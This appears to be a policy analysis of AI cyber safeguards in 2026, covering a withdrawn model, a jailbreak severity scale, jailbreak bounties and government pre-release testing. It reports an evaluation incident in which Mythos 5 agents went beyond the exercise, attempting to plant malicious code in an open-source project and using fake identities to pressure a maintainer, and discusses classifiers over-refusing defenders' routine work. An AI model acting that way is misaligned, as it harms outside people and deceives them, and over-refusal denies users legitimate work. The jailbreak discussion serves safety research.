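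The new classifier fits poorly with Anthropic's classes. Amazon's researchers had asked for repairs to code whose flaws were mostly simple or known, which is close to Anthropic's description of benign use. Anthropic itself called the results "routine defensive cybersecurity work". It said it acted out of caution, but it also needed the government to lift the order. Anthropic reports that testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, it weakens the case for having withdrawn the model.

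### Complaints from defenders and researchers

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it didn't publish a rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that such work is what defenders do every day. She expected the burden to fall hardest on organisations that need help but will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers turned to foreign and open models. She also thought every American developer was now under pressure to block too much, for fear of being singled out.

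People had also complained about the safeguards before the withdrawal. Security workers joked on launch day that they couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic tasks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported. When Resilient Cyber's writer used Fable 5 to look for academic work on jailbreaks, the classifier passed the question to Opus 4.8.

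Model testers had the same difficulty. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had started keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. That policy is also a safeguard, because it helps Anthropic investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic says the policy has a real downside with customers.

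As in biology, developers can reduce these errors by vetting users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes two tiers for security professionals. Members of Daybreak Blue can use general models for authorised defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red also covers more advanced and offensive tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a more capable specialist model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It had trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. But a small hospital or charity may not have anyone who could apply for such access.

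### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic also proposed a common way to grade jailbreaks, so that developers would know which to fix first and governments would know when to act. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
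| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools or weaker models do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets does it work on? | A single flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
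| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy or public it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of level 4, and a basic database attack that appears in common tutorials as an example of level 0.

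Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point on every criterion also multiplied the risk by a fixed amount, adding points would mean multiplying risks, much as expected harm multiplies probability by severity. If each point tripled the risk, two extra points would mean nine times the risk. Anthropic doesn't specify a multiple and calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the levels are better for sorting jailbreaks than for estimating damage.

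The rule about capability gain is easiest to see with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that could find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The model would give an attacker something new and valuable, so its capability gain would be high and the jailbreak would count as severe. If someone jailbroke a present-day model and it found Log4Shell, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

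Based on Anthropic's test results, the flaws in Amazon's report would also score zero for capability gain. A government using the scale would have needed evidence of uplift on harder code to treat the jailbreak as urgent, no matter how many people had heard about it. Publicity still matters once there is some uplift, because discoverability measures how easily attackers can learn a technique. This is sensible, since a published jailbreak reaches more attackers than a secret one.

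### What the scale leaves to judgement

Assessors still have to decide which tools to compare a model with. Anthropic's comparison includes other companies' AI models, so each developer could rate its own jailbreaks at zero because its rivals' models give the same help, even if all of them together make attacks much easier. California's SB 53 avoids this by excluding other foundation models. But read strictly, that approach might require a developer to block work that defenders can already do with a dozen other models. Anthropic's baseline is more useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix next, and California's for judging how much risk the industry creates.

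Scoring breadth can also understate a jailbreak's danger. A jailbreak that revealed only Log4Shell in 2021 would score zero for breadth because it worked on a single flaw, and this would lower its total. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise a level, but not lower it, when the rubric understates the danger. Its examples include a new, critical flaw in widely deployed software and a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon. Moussouris said Amazon's technique couldn't be fixed soon, but it's unclear from Anthropic's draft whether assessors could raise a jailbreak above level 0 for that reason if it provides no capability gain.

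Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams used CVSS for years to decide which flaws to fix first, although it doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what an attacker could reach through it. The article cites research showing that prioritising by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing flaws at random. A jailbreak score has a similar gap, because the same technique is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer service chatbot.

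The writer also objects to developers owning a scale that rates their own products. He would prefer that a body such as OWASP own it. OWASP is a security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and he discloses that he is a founding member of that project. His objection is still good, because a developer has an interest in finding a capability gain of zero.

Another open question is how quickly a developer should respond to a jailbreak. When Anthropic announced the scale, it committed to immediately begin mitigating the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It didn't set deadlines for less severe ones.

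### Bounties for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty, in 2024, had already listed cybersecurity alongside CBRN weapons as an area of interest, but all ten of its test questions were about CBRN weapons. When Fable 5 returned, the company opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model for review. A new team watches the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic announced no prizes at launch, which makes the programme closer to a reporting channel than a bounty. No results from it appear to be public.

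OpenAI has no public bounty for cyber jailbreaks. Its general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and the private campaigns it names there concern biological risks. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that exceptional reports of ordinary software flaws could earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, over three times the top prize for a biological jailbreak. Google helped draft the severity scale but doesn't appear to offer a bounty for cyber jailbreaks either.

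A cyber bounty is harder to design than a biological one. A developer can give biologists a fixed list of questions that a model should never answer for a novice, but many cyber tasks are acceptable or dangerous depending on who owns the target. The severity scale could help because a developer could base payments on capability gain and breadth. Researchers would then earn little for showing, as Amazon's researchers did, that a model will do something weaker models also do.

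0DIN, a company-run bounty programme for flaws in AI models, said it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the one that made headlines. It said the number of known techniques a model withstands is a better measure than any single viral bypass. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding more jailbreaks, and a plain count doesn't distinguish minor ones from severe ones. But a government would learn more from tracking many techniques over time than from one alarming report.

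### Grave risk or headline?

Some of the work that followed the order could reduce serious risks. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, significant computing power for joint research, and rapid notice of important jailbreaks. It also set up the round-the-clock team and published the severity scale. Anthropic might have done some of this anyway, but the withdrawal gave it an urgent commercial reason to do it, especially because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

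The clearest movement of staff came in the month before the launch, when Anthropic transferred people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. The order came later, so it can't explain the transfers. Nor can a formal threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the 2024 and 2025 versions set none for cyberattacks. Mythos's abilities are a more likely reason, but government influence is also possible, because Anthropic says it had been working closely with federal officials on AI security since about late April.

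The stricter cyber safeguards that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 on 9 July are harder to interpret. They fit Moussouris's warning about pressure on other developers, but OpenAI said it was being conservative while it strengthened the system against adaptive attacks. It also gave users an easy way to retry blocked requests on a weaker model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, blocking too much also creates a security risk, because it delays defenders in repairing their systems.

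The new Fable 5 classifier is the best evidence that the order steered effort toward a risk that made headlines. The harm the classifier prevents depends on how many attackers would use the technique, how much uplift they would get and how much damage they could do. For the flaws Amazon tested, the uplift was close to zero, so blocking the technique prevented almost no harm, however destructive cyberattacks can be. Blocking it could prevent more harm on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that other models miss. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a comparison of the models on such code, which would show whether the classifier provides any protection to justify the time defenders lost.

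## June to December 2026: Who tests models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models early. Over the next four months, his administration also held back the general release of an OpenAI model and asked developers to keep new models from British testers. Officials gained real influence over releases, but the tests they described mostly measured models' hacking ability. It is unclear how much the tests examined safeguards.

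### The June order

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process. Officials develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, so that organisations such as critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early.

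An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to TechTarget (2026). Thirty days is enough to measure what a model can do, but probably not to repair its safeguards. An evaluation that took the EU code's suggested minimum of 20 business days would leave almost no time to fix a flaw and test again.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post denying that the government was overseeing AI models and saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework was final.

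### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day.

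An October 2026 Lawfare analysis calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues similarly that the process was voluntary in name only, because the export controls on Anthropic had shown other developers what could happen to them, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request and waited for permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the other side of American politics, and its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

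By July the government was also choosing who got early access to new models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases.

"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but an ordinary licence comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. The legal site Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But if a company agrees to an informal request, a court has nothing to rule on. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this version arbitrary and suspects that officials were pursuing a feud with Anthropic. The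 lack of criteria also weakens the effect on safeguards, because a developer can't tell which improvements would get its model released sooner.

### CAISI and the unpublished framework

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main civilian tester. The Commerce Department gave the US AI Safety Institute this name in 2025, along with a remit that includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under its old name, it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, jointly with its British counterpart. Besides models' abilities, it has examined their safeguards, including early versions of Anthropic's classifiers and the cyber protections on Fable 5.

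CAISI made new arrangements for voluntary testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, but the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear what standards CAISI would use. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. A joint assessment with the British still appeared in July, though it covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

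CAISI's role in the new framework is also uncertain. The order doesn't name it, and puts the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models qualify. The administration has declined to publish the framework, so outsiders don't know what the threshold is, whether any tests concern biology, whether anyone tries to jailbreak the models, or what result would delay a release. Several senators have written to ask for details.

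Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers. But the government could publish which kinds of harm it tests for, and whether it tests safeguards, without revealing the test questions.

### British testers lose early access

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

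Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners abroad.

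The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the change on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. Developers may therefore share models with AISI again. Neither company immediately commented, and it isn't clear which model AISI was to receive first under the new policy.

The American reasoning makes sense for cyberattacks, because a government that sees a model first can patch its systems first. But the request covered whole models, so it would also have delayed British tests of their biological safeguards. Earlier tests of those safeguards had led OpenAI and Anthropic to make changes. AISI can still test a model after release, but by then any weakness has already reached the public. It published results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

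### AISI pauses its riskiest cyber tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation that AISI ran in late July, in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%).

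In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within an hour. They found no evidence of harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The incident is therefore not evidence that the safeguards on public models had failed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

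AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most of its evaluations. By then, several of its teams had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of each test, and reviewed how they design tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

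For part of September, AISI had no pre-release access to some of the newest models and could not run its riskiest cyber tests on the models it did have. Companies and governments rely on a small number of expert testers, and one accident can take some of them away from testing for weeks.

### What power over a release adds

A voluntary tester can tell a company that its safeguard is weak, but the company can release the model anyway. An official who can delay the release makes a strong safeguard worth more to the company. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections loses $40 million a year by running bioweapon classifiers. If it launches one major model a year and a month's delay would cost it $400 million, strong classifiers pay for themselves when they cut the chance of that delay by more than ten percentage points.

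This works only if officials test the classifiers. If they look only at what the model can do with its safeguards off, the classifiers don't affect their decision and the developer still loses $40 million. The June order has this weakness as written. A model qualifies because of its cyber abilities, however good its safeguards are, and the order doesn't call for testing the safeguards by attacking them. A developer has little reason to improve a safeguard that nobody tests, though officials need to measure abilities first to know which safeguards matter.

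The two cases from the summer give only partial evidence about how well this power works. The withdrawal of Fable 5 led Anthropic to produce a new classifier in less than three weeks, but the technique it was meant to block gave attackers very little. An official with power over releases can misdirect a company's effort as quickly as improve it. OpenAI fixed the cyber jailbreaks AISI had found in GPT-5.6 before the general launch, but this case is harder to judge because OpenAI was already working with AISI voluntarily and the government hasn't explained what changed between its request and its approval.

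Giving testers this power could also make companies less open with them than they have been with AISI. But the power would apply to developers with weak safeguards, who have little reason to volunteer for testing.

### Cyber before biology

The order's tests cover only cyber abilities, and the order never mentions biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has a broader remit, but its recent publications also lean toward cyber. Between January and October 2026, it published at least seven posts on how well models carry out cyberattacks, and two on biology. The imbalance in its actual work may be smaller, since findings about biology are often too dangerous to publish.

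Governments had good reasons to act on cyber risks first. Mythos had shown a sudden increase in hacking ability, and agents had already broken into real companies. A hacking test also gives a result in hours or days, while the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift took eight weeks and was still inconclusive.

Early access is also more useful against cyberattacks than against biological ones. In 30 days, defenders can use a new model to find and repair many flaws in their software, but a health service could do little to prepare for a new pathogen. Protection against biological misuse therefore depends more on the safeguards around the model, which the order doesn't cover. If biological misuse carries the larger expected harm, as Amodei and many biosecurity experts believe, the American framework leaves out the tests that would help most.

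*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), from Britain's Cabinet Office, announces £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the companies' share consists of credits for their own models, which probably cost them less than the stated value. The lab will initially work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This could reduce deaths whichever model an attacker used, including an open one, but it won't show whether a company's classifiers work.

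### Proposals for mandatory testing

In November 2026 Amodei proposed going further than the June order. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for a law requiring leading developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let big developers shape the rules to suit themselves.

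Before Amodei published his plan, AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warned that licensing adapts slowly and can shield established companies from newer ones. Shielding established companies is a real risk if every developer has to pay for the same tests, because small companies can least afford them. A law could reduce that risk by covering only the most capable models, as Amodei's plan does by focusing on leading developers.

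The James Madison Institute raised a more serious objection, that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including over what a model may say. The disputes of 2026 make this easy to imagine. But the government already has much of that leverage under informal arrangements, with no published criteria to restrain it. A statute that set out the tests, gave officials a deadline and let companies appeal to a court would probably be harder to abuse than the present system.

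Any such law would have to address what the testers should examine, which the June order left open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written to strengthen the order, argues that the public should have evidence it can verify, and shouldn't have to accept AI systems on trust in institutions alone. For misuse, that evidence would have to include attempts to break the safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity. If the law required tests of hacking ability alone, it would give developers no new reason to maintain their bioweapon classifiers.
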